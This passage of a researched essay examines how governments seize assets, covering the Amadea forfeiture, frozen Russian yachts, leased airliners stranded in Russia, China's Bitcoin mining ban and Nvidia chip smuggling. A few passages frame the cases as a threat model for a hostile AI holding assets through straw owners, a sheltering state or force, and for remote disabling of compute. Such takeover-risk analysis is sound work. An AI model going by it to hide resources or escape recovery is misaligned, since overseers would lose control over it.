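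Selling the Equanimity took fourteen months, which was fast, probably in large part because Low was absent and his home government wanted the money. The price was poor, though some of the loss came from ordinary ageing, which Low would have borne too if he had sold.

### Hotels, a film and a prime minister

American prosecutors estimated that Low and others took about $4.5 billion from 1MDB between 2009 and 2015. Some of it became property that they could trace in the same way as the yacht:

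- Low's share in the Park Lane Hotel in Manhattan produced about $140 million.
- Red Granite, a production company that Najib's stepson had helped to found, paid $60 million in 2018 to settle claims over *The Wolf of Wall Street* and other films.
- The model Miranda Kerr gave up jewellery worth $8.1 million that Low had given her. The actor Leonardo DiCaprio surrendered a Picasso, a Basquiat, and an Oscar that Marlon Brando had won.

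In 2019 Low and his family gave up their claims to assets worth more than $700 million without admitting wrongdoing. After a further settlement in 2024, the Justice Department said it had returned, or helped return, about $1.4 billion to Malaysia. That is a little under a third of the stolen money. The largest payer was Goldman Sachs, the bank that had arranged 1MDB's bond sales, which in 2020 agreed to pay Malaysia $2.5 billion and to guarantee a further $1.4 billion of recoveries. As in the Madoff case, more money came from a solvent firm that had dealt with the wrongdoer than from anything he had bought.

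The most consequential spending was political. According to prosecutors, $681 million of 1MDB money reached Najib's bank accounts in March 2013, a few weeks before a general election. He sent about $620 million back out that August, and has said he believed the money was a gift from Saudi Arabia. His coalition won, and he governed for five more years. In 2015, while investigators were examining 1MDB, he replaced the attorney general. Nobody knows how many votes the money brought him, and he might have won without it. But if it helped him win, it helped keep him in office for five years in which Malaysia did not seriously try to recover anything, and the later sale of a yacht did not make up for that delay.

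### Forfeitable because of its running costs

The Justice Department sought forfeiture of the Amadea, a 106-metre yacht, over alleged sanctions violations; nobody accused Kerimov of buying it with stolen money. The Treasury had sanctioned him in April 2018 as a Russian official, which barred American people and banks from almost all dealings with him or his property. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture* (2023) alleged that he had arranged to buy the yacht in 2021, for a price in euros, and that people acting for him then paid for maintenance and supplies in dollars that passed through American banks.

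Wilfully breaking sanctions is a crime, and the money-laundering statute lists it as "specified unlawful activity". Sending money into or out of the United States to promote such activity is itself money laundering, and property involved in money laundering can be forfeited. The complaint therefore stressed that the Amadea needed constant payments for fuel, fees and upkeep to remain a working vessel.

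Ford O'Brien Landy's *Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), written by lawyers for the registered owner, puts the payments at $1.2 million and the yacht's value at $300 million. The Eighth Amendment forbids a forfeiture that is grossly disproportionate to the offence, so a real owner could have used that difference to challenge the forfeiture, but no court has ruled on the question.

The forfeiture theory in the Amadea case helps show whether money spent before exposure is safe. The purchase itself gave prosecutors little to work with, but they could build a case on the yacht's continuing expenses because some of the payments had to go through banks that were under orders to refuse Kerimov. A painting in a private vault would not have given them this basis for a case.

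### From Lautoka to San Diego

On 13 April 2022, a federal judge in Washington issued a warrant to seize the Amadea, which was then in Fiji. American officers cannot enforce such a warrant in a foreign port, so the United States asked Fiji for legal assistance. Fiji's High Court registered the warrant in early May, and lawyers for the registered owner asked for a stay (Ha, 2022, *The U.S. is seizing a $325 million helipad-equipped megayacht in Fiji*). The yacht was detained at Lautoka, on the west coast of Fiji's main island (Fiji Times, *Fiji seized superyacht “Amadea” finally sold by US government*). It reached Honolulu on 16 June with a new crew hired by the Americans, and went on to San Diego.

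The Amadea's users lost the yacht within about two months of the warrant, but the government did not file the lawsuit to decide who owned it until October 2023. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against $300 Million Superyacht*, an official attributed the gap to the effort of gathering evidence of Kerimov's interest.

### The judge who would not allow an early sale

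In February 2024 the government asked for permission to sell the Amadea before the case ended and keep the money in its place. Ho (2024) recorded in *Opinion and Order* that maintenance cost about $600,000 a month, and that a share of the annual insurance premium brought the monthly total to $743,750. A surveyor had valued the yacht at $230 million in October 2022, so the government was spending nearly 4% of that value a year.

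The rules allow an early sale if the cost of keeping property is "excessive" or out of proportion to its value. The government argued that the Amadea's upkeep, at $743,750 a month, was plainly excessive. Judge Dale Ho replied that "excessive" means higher than usual, so the government would have to show that the Amadea cost more to keep than similar yachts, and it had offered no evidence of this. The claimants, citing public sources, said that a yacht's annual upkeep can reach 10% of its value, which the government did not dispute.

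The government's best precedent was the Galactica Star, a 65-metre yacht that had cost about $170,000 a month before a Texas court let the government sell it. But in that case the United States and Nigeria, the main claimant, had jointly requested the sale, and nobody had opposed it. Ho refused to allow the sale of the Amadea in June 2024.

His reading of the word is sensible, since it stops the state from selling property merely because it is expensive, but the result was wasteful. A sale would have turned a decaying asset into cash for whichever side won, and the claimants had tried to sell the yacht themselves. Fifteen months passed between the refusal and the auction, which added about $11 million in upkeep by the government's own figure. The government might have done better to argue that the yacht was losing value, since the rules allow a sale on that ground.

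### An owner with nothing on board

The only claim came from Eduard Khudainatov, a former head of the Russian oil company Rosneft, and his company Millemarin, which held legal title to the Amadea. He said that he had commissioned the yacht and still owned it, and that he had spent about €1.46 billion on yachts between 2012 and 2014. Nobody disputed the title, but the government argued that he held it for somebody else.

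The evidence came mostly from a contract of September 2021, in which Millemarin agreed to sell the yacht for €225 million to Errigal, a Cayman Islands company less than a week old. On paper, Errigal belonged to Evgeny Kochman, whose firm Imperial Yachts managed the Amadea. The Justice Department said that Imperial offered clients chains of shell companies with a stand-in at the end, so that finding the registered owner would not reveal the real one. Once the buyer had paid the first €45 million, the contract allowed him to use the yacht and required him to pay its running costs. He had paid the rest by the end of October, but Millemarin kept the title.

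Khudainatov said the parties had cancelled the deal, but he never answered questions about it under oath. He missed three depositions, one of them after reporting a medical emergency at 3 a.m. on the day the government's lawyers were due to travel. In January 2025 Ho heard five live witnesses over four days, watched recorded testimony from fifteen more, and excluded Khudainatov's written statement as hearsay, according to *Findings of Fact and Conclusion of Law*.

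In March 2025 the judge concluded that Khudainatov had been a straw owner of the Amadea since the 2021 contract and had no standing to contest its forfeiture. Only Kerimov's family had used the yacht after that date. With no claimant left, the judge entered a default judgment the next day and a final judgment of forfeiture a week later.

The Second Circuit affirmed on 1 June 2026, in an opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Eduard Yurievich Khudainatov*. Khudainatov argued that legal title was enough for standing, and that he had commissioned the yacht, used it and kept it insured. The judges answered that a person who holds title for somebody else loses nothing when the state takes the property. Khudainatov's family had stopped using the yacht after the contract, he had no belongings aboard when officers seized it, and he could not show that he had paid for insurance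 since.

Khudainatov's lawyers have one strong objection, which is that the government never had to prove its case, although Congress gave it the burden of proof in forfeitures in 2000. Ho found that Kerimov's family held the benefits of ownership, not that Kerimov himself did. The lawyers say the family were not under sanctions, so the government should have lost on those facts. Ho's findings do list Kerimov's wife and daughter as sanctioned, but the Treasury seems to have added them only after the seizure. If the yacht was really theirs, the payments at issue would therefore have been lawful. Because the case ended in a default judgment, nobody had to resolve this. *Russian Billionaire Takes Yacht Forfeiture Suit To High Court* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported on 2 November that Khudainatov has taken the case to the Supreme Court.

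Even so, those best placed to testify about the yacht's ownership had the opportunity to do so. Errigal had signed the contract to buy it but filed no claim. Kerimov could have filed a claim only by admitting that he owned the yacht, which was the fact the government most needed to prove. The arrangement that kept his name off the documents also left nobody able to contest the forfeiture in court.

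A straw owner therefore protects an asset well until the real owner is discovered, but very little after that. An AI that owned things this way would be in a worse position than Kerimov, because it could not file a claim even if it were willing to come forward.

### What the Amadea fetched

Sealed bidding closed on 10 September 2025. According to SuperyachtNews' *US government sells sanctioned Amadea*, bidders needed a net worth of at least $500 million and a $10 million deposit, and the government sold the yacht as is, without warranties. Khudainatov's lawyer warned that a buyer could face years of litigation in foreign courts, and said the government would have to repay the yacht's full value if the appeal succeeded.

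The US Marshals Service, which runs such sales, did not publish the Amadea's buyer or price. The Moscow Times' *Russian Billionaire's Seized Superyacht Sold to Family of Trump-Linked Dubai Tycoon* (2025) reported that the new registered owner had the same Dubai address as a property owned by Hussain Sajwani's company, Damac. Later, CNBC's *Megayacht Amadea sold for $187 million to Dubai billionaire with Trump ties* found the price in a government document and named the buyer as Sajwani's son Abbas. Damac has a business partnership with the Trump Organization. Neither report shows that this affected the sale, but it is hard to check when officials keep the result secret.

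Whether $187 million was a bad price depends on the valuation used. SuperyachtNews' *The certificate and the price* calculates a 42.5% discount from a press-reported value of $325 million. Against the surveyor's $230 million, the discount was about 19%, part of which would reflect three years of ageing. Abbas Sajwani later told *Forbes* that he had turned down an offer for much more than he paid, and that he had beaten the next bidder by only $1 million. If both statements are true, bidders probably offered less because of the legal risk, and a private seller with undisputed title would have got more.

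CNBC puts the total cost of keeping the yacht at about $36 million, while an earlier estimate in Marine Industry News was $32 million. Using the higher figure, the government cleared about $151 million before legal costs, or 58% of what the buyer had paid in 2021. The attorney general promised in 2022 to send the proceeds of such seizures to Ukraine, but the government has not announced what it will do with the money.

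### Yachts that nobody forfeited

Governments detained many other Russian yachts in 2022, usually by freezing them. Forbes' *Zapljena jahti ruskih oligarha pretvorila se u skupi fijasko*, an article in Bosnian, lists at least 20 yachts, worth about $4.3 billion at the time, in 11 Western jurisdictions. More than four years later, governments had confiscated four and sold three, and two had gone back to their owners. Forbes estimated that only the United States and Antigua and Barbuda had made any money after costs, and none of it seemed to have reached Ukraine.

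The authorities cannot simply sell a yacht they have only frozen. Sailing Yacht A has been in the Gulf of Trieste since March 2022. *Frozen superyachts* (Votat, 2026) reports local estimates that keeping it there cost about €27,000 a day and that the Italian state had spent more than €40 million in total. Some of the money reportedly went on air conditioning to protect an art collection. In November, the plan was to move the yacht to Ancona for repairs, and no sale was expected.

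Who pays to maintain a frozen yacht varies by country. Votat and Williams explain in *The cost of waiting* that in France and Spain the owner remains responsible for the yacht, but needs official permission to pay from his frozen funds. If he stops paying, no one has a clear duty to look after it, and the port or shipyard steps in to keep it safe. In Germany, according to press reports, the shipbuilder Lürssen looked after the Dilbar for more than four years without payment.

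Votat and Williams recommend selling a seized yacht early and holding the money until the dispute ends. European countries had until 23 November 2026 to adopt into national law a directive that requires them to allow such sales in certain circumstances. Votat doubts that the directive will change much, because several countries already had this power and rarely used it for yachts. She attributes this to the kind of order under which each yacht was held, the difficulty of proving ownership, and poor coordination between the authorities.

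Votat's account of the Royal Romance, in *Royal Romance and the price of Europe's sanctions success*, supports her argument. The yacht sits in Croatia while a Ukrainian agency tries to sell it. Two attempts in 2024 failed, one because the Croatian court found no formally recognised indictment. Votat estimates that holding the yacht costs about €20 million a year.

A forfeiture warrant does not guarantee a quick resolution either. Spanish police and the FBI seized the Tango in Mallorca in April 2022 under an American warrant, and it is still there. Votat notes in *Motoryacht Tango* that the yacht no longer has the classification certificate that insurers and buyers rely on. Estimates of the cost to American taxpayers range from $14 million, in *Forbes*, to more than €40 million, in the article by Votat and Williams. The yacht was worth about $90 million when seized, so if the higher estimate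 is right, its upkeep has already cost about half that amount.

A freeze works almost as well as a forfeiture if a government only wants to stop someone from using a yacht. The owner of Sailing Yacht A has been without it for more than four years. But he may get it back, and he may have a claim against the state if officials let it deteriorate.

### What a physical thing offers the state

A superyacht is close to an ideal target because it is too large to hide and needs a crew, regular supplies and port calls. Its managers also keep records, and those records provided much of the government's evidence against the Amadea. The yacht's identity could not be disputed, whereas tracing the cash that Madoff's investors had passed on led to years of argument.

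Seizure also deprives owners of possession long before a court settles ownership. Low lost the use of his yacht the day Indonesian police boarded it, apart from the confusion that followed the Jakarta ruling. Kerimov's family lost the use of theirs almost three years before a court decided who owned it. In a clawback, by contrast, the recipient can usually keep using the money until the trustee wins. For someone who fears what an owner might do with an asset, the date of seizure matters far more than the date of judgment, and both yachts were seized quickly once they entered a cooperative country's waters.

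A state that seizes a yacht also takes on the owner's expenses. It must pay the crew and the insurer, and it cannot earn anything from the yacht in the meantime. Selling early would limit these expenses, but a defendant can oppose a sale at little cost to himself while the state pays the bills. The American government avoided a further delay by auctioning the Amadea before the Second Circuit ruled on the appeal. Waiting for that ruling would have cost nearly $7 million more, and the petition to the Supreme Court would have added to that.

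Seized yachts are especially expensive to hold because they depreciate, need constant care and appeal to very few buyers. A warehouse or a parcel of land would cost a government much less to hold, and seizing it would deprive a hostile owner of something more useful.

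## Leased aircraft kept in Russia

The owners of the two yachts lost them because Indonesia and Fiji were willing to help. Russia's government was unwilling to help return several hundred foreign-owned airliners, so they stayed in the country in 2022. Nobody disputed who owned the airliners, and anyone could follow their flights online, yet the owners never got most of them back.

Airlines often rent aircraft from a leasing company, the lessor, which remains the owner and can demand the aircraft back if the airline breaks the contract. The aviation data firm Cirium counted 777 leased aircraft with Russian operators in February 2022, 515 of them from foreign lessors, according to Vedomosti's *«Аэрофлоту» нужно $100 млн для завершения страхового урегулирования по бортам* (2026). The 515 were worth about $10 billion, and 407 of them stayed in Russia, according to Estado de Minas' *O que impede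 a devolução de mais de 200 aviões arrendados* (2026).

### From sanctions to an export ban in two weeks

According to Mr Justice Butcher's judgment in the London High Court case *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the United States tightened its export controls on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The next day the European Union banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave lessors until 28 March to wind up existing leases. Britain followed on 1 March but gave lessors no time to wind up theirs.

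Lessors therefore had to end the leases or break the law. AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked its Russian customers on 26 February to fly its aircraft to France, Spain or Ireland. It had terminated all their leases by 10 March.

On 27 February 2022 Russia's Prosecutor General warned that helping a foreign state or organisation act against Russia's security could be treason. On 5 March the aviation regulator advised airlines to stop taking foreign-registered aircraft abroad, where creditors might detain them. Russia banned the export of aircraft and engines from 10 March.

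Many of the aircraft were on Bermuda's register, and Bermuda suspended their airworthiness certificates on 12 March 2022. Two days later President Putin signed a law that let the Russian regulator issue its own certificates. Under rules adopted on 19 March, an airline could put a leased aircraft on the Russian register without the owner's consent and without proof that the foreign register had removed it. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, allows an aircraft only one registration at a time. These aircraft now had two, and most other countries considered the Russian one unlawful.

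The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told senators that month that Western workshops would not even release the aircraft, because "we took someone else's property". By June he was denying that Russia had expropriated anything, arguing that airlines were still paying rent. They paid it in roubles into special Russian accounts, which the lessors cannot use while sanctions last (The Insider, *Правительство разрешит российским авиакомпаниям еще два года пользоваться иностранными самолетами*).

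### A treaty without police

The Cape Town Convention of 2001, which Russia joined in 2011, lets a lessor terminate the lease and take possession of the aircraft when an airline defaults. An airline can also sign an irrevocable authorisation in advance, which the lessor can present to the aviation authority if the airline defaults. The authority must then strike the aircraft off its register and help it leave the country. These rights make lending against aircraft safer, so airlines in countries that honour them can usually borrow more cheaply.

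Each step depends on officials in the country where the aircraft is parked. Bermuda could cancel a registration from abroad, but a jet in Moscow still needed a crew, fuel, clearance from air traffic control and permission from Russian customs. The export ban ruled out customs permission, and a Russian judge who ordered an aircraft's return would have been defying the government. The convention gives lessors rights against an airline that refuses to give up an aircraft, but it relies on the state to make the airline comply and provides no way to compel the state.

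### How some aircraft got out

In March 2022 Savelyev said that Russia had lost 78 aircraft, and a year later he put the number at 75. About a quarter of them had been abroad for maintenance when the war began. The difference between 515 and 407 is 108, probably larger because it includes aircraft that airlines later returned or bought.

AerCap tracked its aircraft and waited for one to leave Russian airspace. It then sent the local aviation authority its termination notice, with a letter from the registering country confirming that the aircraft was no longer certified to fly, and asked the authority to ground it. AerCap recovered 18 of 28 aircraft from three charter airlines with Turkish connections, either this way or by agreement. Most of the 18 had been outside Russia at the time of the invasion. The airline cooperated in all but one of these recoveries.

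Some Russian airlines secretly helped lessors recover their aircraft. Azur Air could not get permission to fly an AerCap jet to Turkey, where lessors had already repossessed many aircraft, so it arranged a flight to Egypt instead. It told AerCap that after landing, staff would pull out some circuit plugs and report a technical fault, giving AerCap time to apply to have the jet arrested. The plan worked, but Egypt, under pressure from Russia, held on to the aircraft until after AerCap's representatives met its aviation minister in October. An executive of Dubai Aerospace Enterprise (DAE), another lessor, flew to Moscow in the second week of the war to meet his customers. One of them later tipped him off about a flight to Mexico City, where DAE repossessed the aircraft.

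Without the airline's help, lessors depended on foreign officials. The Dominican Republic let two AerCap jets leave despite AerCap's requests, though the company caught up with one in Egypt. In June 2022 a court in Sri Lanka ordered the arrest of an Aeroflot aircraft that AerCap owned. Russia threatened to withdraw a facility for exporting oil and gas to Sri Lanka, Aeroflot said it would stop flying there, and the authorities released the aircraft after four days.

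### Insurers took the loss

Most lessors got money instead of aircraft, and some of it came from Russia. From 2023, Russian insurers and airlines paid lessors to give up their claims and title. NLK-Finans, a state-controlled company, became the owner and leased the aircraft back to the airlines. The government set aside almost 297 billion roubles from its National Wealth Fund for 162 aircraft, according to Vedomosti. That is roughly $3.5 billion at the average exchange rate for 2023, or more than $21 million per aircraft, compared with an average value of about $19 million for the original 515. The comparison is crude because the aircraft differ so much in age and size, but Russia seems to have paid more than a token sum.

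Russian airlines settled 145 aircraft in 2023, nine in 2024 and 50 in 2025 (Vedomosti, *Авиакомпании в 2025 году завершили страховое урегулирование по 50 самолетам*, 2026). The total of 204 is half of the aircraft that had stayed in Russia. The airlines already had the aircraft, but they paid for title because a settled aircraft loses its double registration and can fly abroad without much risk that a lessor will have it arrested. Title therefore still had some value to the lessors, although they could not use it to recover the aircraft.

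AerCap received $1.30 billion from six of these settlements in the second half of 2023, and DAE received about $119 million. For the remaining aircraft, lessors turned to their own insurers, who refused to pay. Six groups of lessors went to trial in London over 147 aircraft and 16 spare engines insured for more than $4.5 billion, and one group settled during the hearings.

The insurers disputed whether an aircraft that was still flying passengers counted as lost. Butcher held that an aircraft is lost once it is more likely than not that its owner will never get it back. He dated the loss to 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect. Before then, some airlines could still return aircraft, and a few did.

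The date also determined which insurers were liable. "All risks" insurers would have been liable if the airlines had chosen to keep the aircraft for commercial reasons, and "war risks" insurers if the government had stopped the aircraft from leaving. The judge found that the government's order was the effective cause, since the airlines would have obeyed it regardless of their own wishes. In June 2025 he held the war-risks insurers liable and ruled that sanctions did not prevent them from paying. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that AerCap was awarded just over $1 billion, compared with the roughly $2 billion it had sought under its all-risks cover.

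In March 2026 the Court of Appeal refused to hear a challenge to the interest on the award. Three weeks later it gave Fidelis, Lloyd's and Chubb permission to appeal on larger questions, including whether there had been a total loss (7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal* (2026)). Chubb and Fidelis had also tried to recover about $340 million of their payments from other war-risks underwriters, but lost in May (Travel Extra's *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* (2026)).

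Some lessors have recovered more than they wrote off. AerCap took a $2.7 billion charge in 2022 (Law Society of Ireland, *AerCap’s $1 billion award in insurance case*, 2025). By August 2026 it had recovered $3 billion before tax (The Currency, *From Russia with love*, 2026), including $28 million that quarter from a Russian airline and its insurer for two aircraft. Mandayam and Catchpole reported for Reuters that Air Lease, an American lessor, had recovered 104% of its write-off by November 2025. These sums include interest or settlements and do not count years of lost rent, and the appeal could still reduce them.

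None of this money got an aircraft out of Russia. Insurers who pay a lessor take over its claims, so every unsettled aircraft can still lead to a lawsuit, as a Russian insurance executive points out in Expert's *Минтранс предложил продлить особый режим эксплуатации иностранных самолетов*. The Russian transport ministry has proposed letting airlines keep the unreturned aircraft until the end of 2028. A creditor who wants his money back should be fairly satisfied with this outcome, but someone who wanted to deprive Russia of the aircraft would not be.

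### Flying without the manufacturers

The sanctions on parts and servicing had to serve that second aim. Western companies stopped maintaining the aircraft and supplying parts, and many people expected the fleet to decay quickly. Putin himself wondered in September 2022 how long Russia could keep flying them: "one year, two, three?"

More than four years after the invasion, most of the fleet was still in service. In June 2026 the newspaper Kommersant found that 130 of 673 aircraft (19.3%) at Russia's 11 largest airlines were idle (reproduced in HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené*, 2026). Up to 10% is normal in the high season (Ekonomichna Pravda's *Санкційний лізинг*), so sanctions might account for about 63 of the idle aircraft. The 673 include aircraft that were never stranded, so the figure is only a guide to how the foreign-owned ones have fared.

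The idle share differs widely from this average at some airlines. State-controlled Aeroflot and its subsidiaries have kept most of their aircraft flying, while the idle share among the other airlines is nearly 30% (The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026)). At S7, the largest private airline, it was about 32%, mostly because of engine trouble on newer Airbuses. Airlines elsewhere have also had to ground newer Airbuses for engine repairs, so sanctions may not be the only cause. Still, the newest aircraft seem to be the hardest to keep flying without their makers' help.

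Long-haul aircraft are in worse condition. Fewer than 60 of the 93 remaining Boeing and Airbus wide-bodies were serviceable in early 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rośnie liczba awarii samolotów rosyjskich linii lotniczych* (2026). Attempts to have engines repaired in Iran had failed, and Russian factories had delivered only one of the 15 new airliners due in 2025.

Keeping the rest flying has made air travel more dangerous. Rzeczpospolita cites an estimate by Novaya Gazeta Europe and a specialist channel that technical failures disrupted about 800 flights in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. Better reporting could explain part of that rise, but the Russian regulator's own findings are stronger evidence. Between 2023 and 2025 it grounded more than 480 aircraft until their operators had corrected faults. That is nearly half of the 1,088 commercial aircraft in use, according to MTV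 Uutiset's *Kyllä, me väärensimme* (2026). Inspectors also found that airlines had falsified maintenance records.

Denying parts and service is therefore a weak substitute for seizure when the holder badly wants to keep the equipment. It raises costs and shortens the equipment's life, but it works slowly, giving the holder years to find other suppliers or accept more risk. Carrying passengers somewhat limits the risk an airline can take, and a holder whose equipment carries no people could take more. Boeing and Airbus could withhold support, but they could not ground the fleet from abroad because an airliner doesn't need its maker's permission to take off. A maker might be able to shut down computing hardware from abroad if it was built to be disabled remotely.

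### The consent of whoever holds the ground

Sanctions also stranded Russian-owned aircraft outside Russia. In 2022 the British airline easyJet ended its leases on six Airbuses that belonged to the Irish arm of a Russian state lessor, and left them in Madrid and at Larnaca in Cyprus. The Irish company went into liquidation in 2023, and its liquidators took possession of the three jets at Larnaca and sold them. Their title was no better than AerCap's, but they could recover the jets because the aircraft were in Cyprus rather than Russia. The liquidators estimate that poor maintenance cut the sale price by at least $32.5 million, and they are suing easyJet for at least $72 million (The Irish Times' *EasyJet sued for $72m by liquidators of Irish arm* (2026)).

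A court can seize an asset it has located only if whoever controls the territory agrees or someone is able and willing to take it by force. No government was going to send soldiers into Russia, a nuclear-armed country, to recover leased airliners. A private group that keeps its assets in a warehouse in an ordinary country has no such protection, because the local police can go in and take them. Karnofsky's imagined AI headquarters would need either a government to shelter it or enough force to make governments hesitate to raid it.

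A government that shelters assets also has its own aims. Tatiana Fileva, a shareholder in S7 and its former chief executive, said in 2023 that airlines did not control which aircraft stayed in Russia and which left. S7 wanted to return two Boeing 737 MAX jets that Russia did not allow to fly, and getting permission took eight months.

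## Mining machines, AI chips and data centres

Servers are harder to trace than the stranded aircraft, which lessors could follow online, because nobody publishes a server's movements and a server fits in the back of a van. Yet people who say that a hostile AI's purchases would be easy to take back are usually thinking of its computers, which they picture as physical objects at a known address that the police could carry away or unplug.

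Computers are physical objects, but whether the authorities can find them depends largely on how many are in one place. How much seizing them achieves depends on what they have already produced.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In June 2021 the Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining, probably the largest attempt so far to clear a country of one kind of computing hardware. Mining machines guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the owner of the first machine to find it receives new coins. The machines do little else and use a lot of electricity. Researchers measure mining in exahashes per second. An exahash is a billion billion guesses.

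The world's total hash rate had fallen to 57 exahashes per second by 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Miners then moved abroad, and by 21 December the rate had reached 194, almost its level before the ban. They had evidently taken much of their hardware with them.

| Country | Share of mining, August 2021 | Share of mining, January 2022 |
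|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | About zero | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |

Power cuts in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners who had chosen Kazakhstan to suspend work. The government also raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered operators.

Reported mining in China dropped to practically nothing in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30 exahashes per second in September, which made China the second-largest mining country three months after the ban. The Centre doubts that anyone could have found or built so much hidden capacity in a month. It gets its location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings, and miners can disguise their location from their pool. The Centre thinks that many Chinese miners probably never stopped, but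 hid their locations while the crackdown was fresh and became less careful later.

The fall to zero was therefore partly an illusion, and mining continued in secret. Four years after the ban, Bitcoin News reported figures from Luxor, a mining services company, that put China at 14% of the world total, behind only the United States and Russia. Luxor may count differently from Cambridge, but its figure of 145 exahashes per second is more than three times what China had in January 2022. Newer and more efficient machines must account for some of the increase.

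A government with extensive police powers thus failed to remove the machines in four years, though it may not have tried very hard. Officials announced the ban to prevent financial crime and instability, and local police have less reason to search for profitable mining machines than for something that might kill people. Unlike most wrongdoers, miners could also keep earning without legal protection, because the Bitcoin network pays whoever solves the puzzle, regardless of identity or location. An AI that needed customers, banks or suppliers to keep its machines running would be more exposed to such a ban.

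### Clearing a site in Wyoming

The American government had an easier task in Cheyenne, Wyoming, because it knew where the mine was. In June 2022 MineOne, a company whose ultimate owners were mostly Chinese nationals, bought 12 acres within a mile of an air force base that houses nuclear missiles, and built a Bitcoin mining centre on the land. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, investigated only after a tip from the public.

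President Biden's order of 13 May 2024, printed in the Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (2024), set three main terms:

- The owners lost all access to the site and its machines at once, including remote access, except for the work of clearing it.
- They had 90 days to remove their equipment and everything they had built.
- They had 120 days to sell the land, and the committee could object to the buyer.

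They also had to certify every week that they were complying. Biden needed only credible evidence that they "might take action that threatens to impair" national security, and he did not accuse them of a crime.

The order made MineOne give up the location, which was enough for the government's purpose. MineOne kept its machines and whatever the buyer paid, and could set the machines up again somewhere less sensitive, so the order was neither a forfeiture nor a clawback.

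A site like this also sells easily. The owner had signed a sale agreement five days before the order, and CoStar's *Wyoming data center site up for grabs* reported that a Las Vegas mining company and the local development group were competing for the property.

However, the order took nearly two years to issue, even though the site was beside a missile base. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024), it was only the eighth such order by any president. The power is also limited to foreign buyers, so it would probably not reach a site that an American company held on an AI's behalf.

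### Chips shipped and chips seized

Mining machines are of little use for anything but mining. The most important chips for AI are graphics processors, mainly from the American company Nvidia, and the United States has restricted exports of the best ones to China since 2022. Smuggling prosecutions give a rough idea of how much of this hardware the authorities catch before it moves out of their reach.

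Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since November 2025 and puts the total value of their chips, servers and payments at about $974 million. A fifth case comes from Taiwan. Most of the figures are allegations.

| Case | What prosecutors say the defendants moved | What agents stopped or seized |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips | 50 H200 chips |
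| Houston, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, including attempts | More than $50 million in chips and cash |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | At least $510 million of servers | Press reports give no figure |
| Los Angeles, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Press reports give no figure |
| Keelung, Taiwan, August 2026 | 74 servers of a batch of 130 | The other 56 apparently never reached China |

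The Tampa defendants allegedly bought chips through a company that posed as an estate agent. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reported that the 50 H200s got through. Dennis, writing a year later from Justice Department releases, reported that agents stopped them, and his account is probably right.

The Houston case has the clearest record of a seizure. The owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling, and the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported and more than $50 million seized. The headline describes the $50 million as chips, but the text includes cash in that figure, so the seized chips were worth at most a little under a third of the $160 million.

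The largest case concerns three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker that prosecutors have not charged. The men allegedly directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million worth went on to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). One has pleaded guilty, another has pleaded not guilty, and the third remains at large. In the Los Angeles case, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

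If the Houston seizure were the only large one, agents would have seized about 5% of the $974 million in the four American cases. This estimate is crude because the $974 million mixes the value of goods with payments received, and agents may have seized hardware without announcing its value. It also leaves out smugglers whom the authorities never found, so the share seized across all smuggling may be lower. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report from spring 2026, cites a senator's office as saying that at least eight Chinese networks had each done more than $100 million of business.

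Once the chips have arrived, finding them does little to help recover them. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Their reported location was then public, but no American or Taiwanese court can send officers to collect them, just as AerCap could not collect its aircraft from Moscow.

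Governments can still block future purchases. On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company under investigation for smuggling, on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling to a listed firm. Commerce agents had spent months on the case before it passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Like a freeze, the listing does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has.

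### Checking where a chip is

If chips could report their location, the authorities might notice a diversion in days instead of years. American law does not yet require this. The closest bill is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March 2026.

Reports differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a House committee press release saying that the Commerce Department would have to set up location verification and chipmakers would have to report signs of diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and that some existing security practices would count towards compliance. Both can be right if the bill requires proof of location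 but lets companies choose the method.

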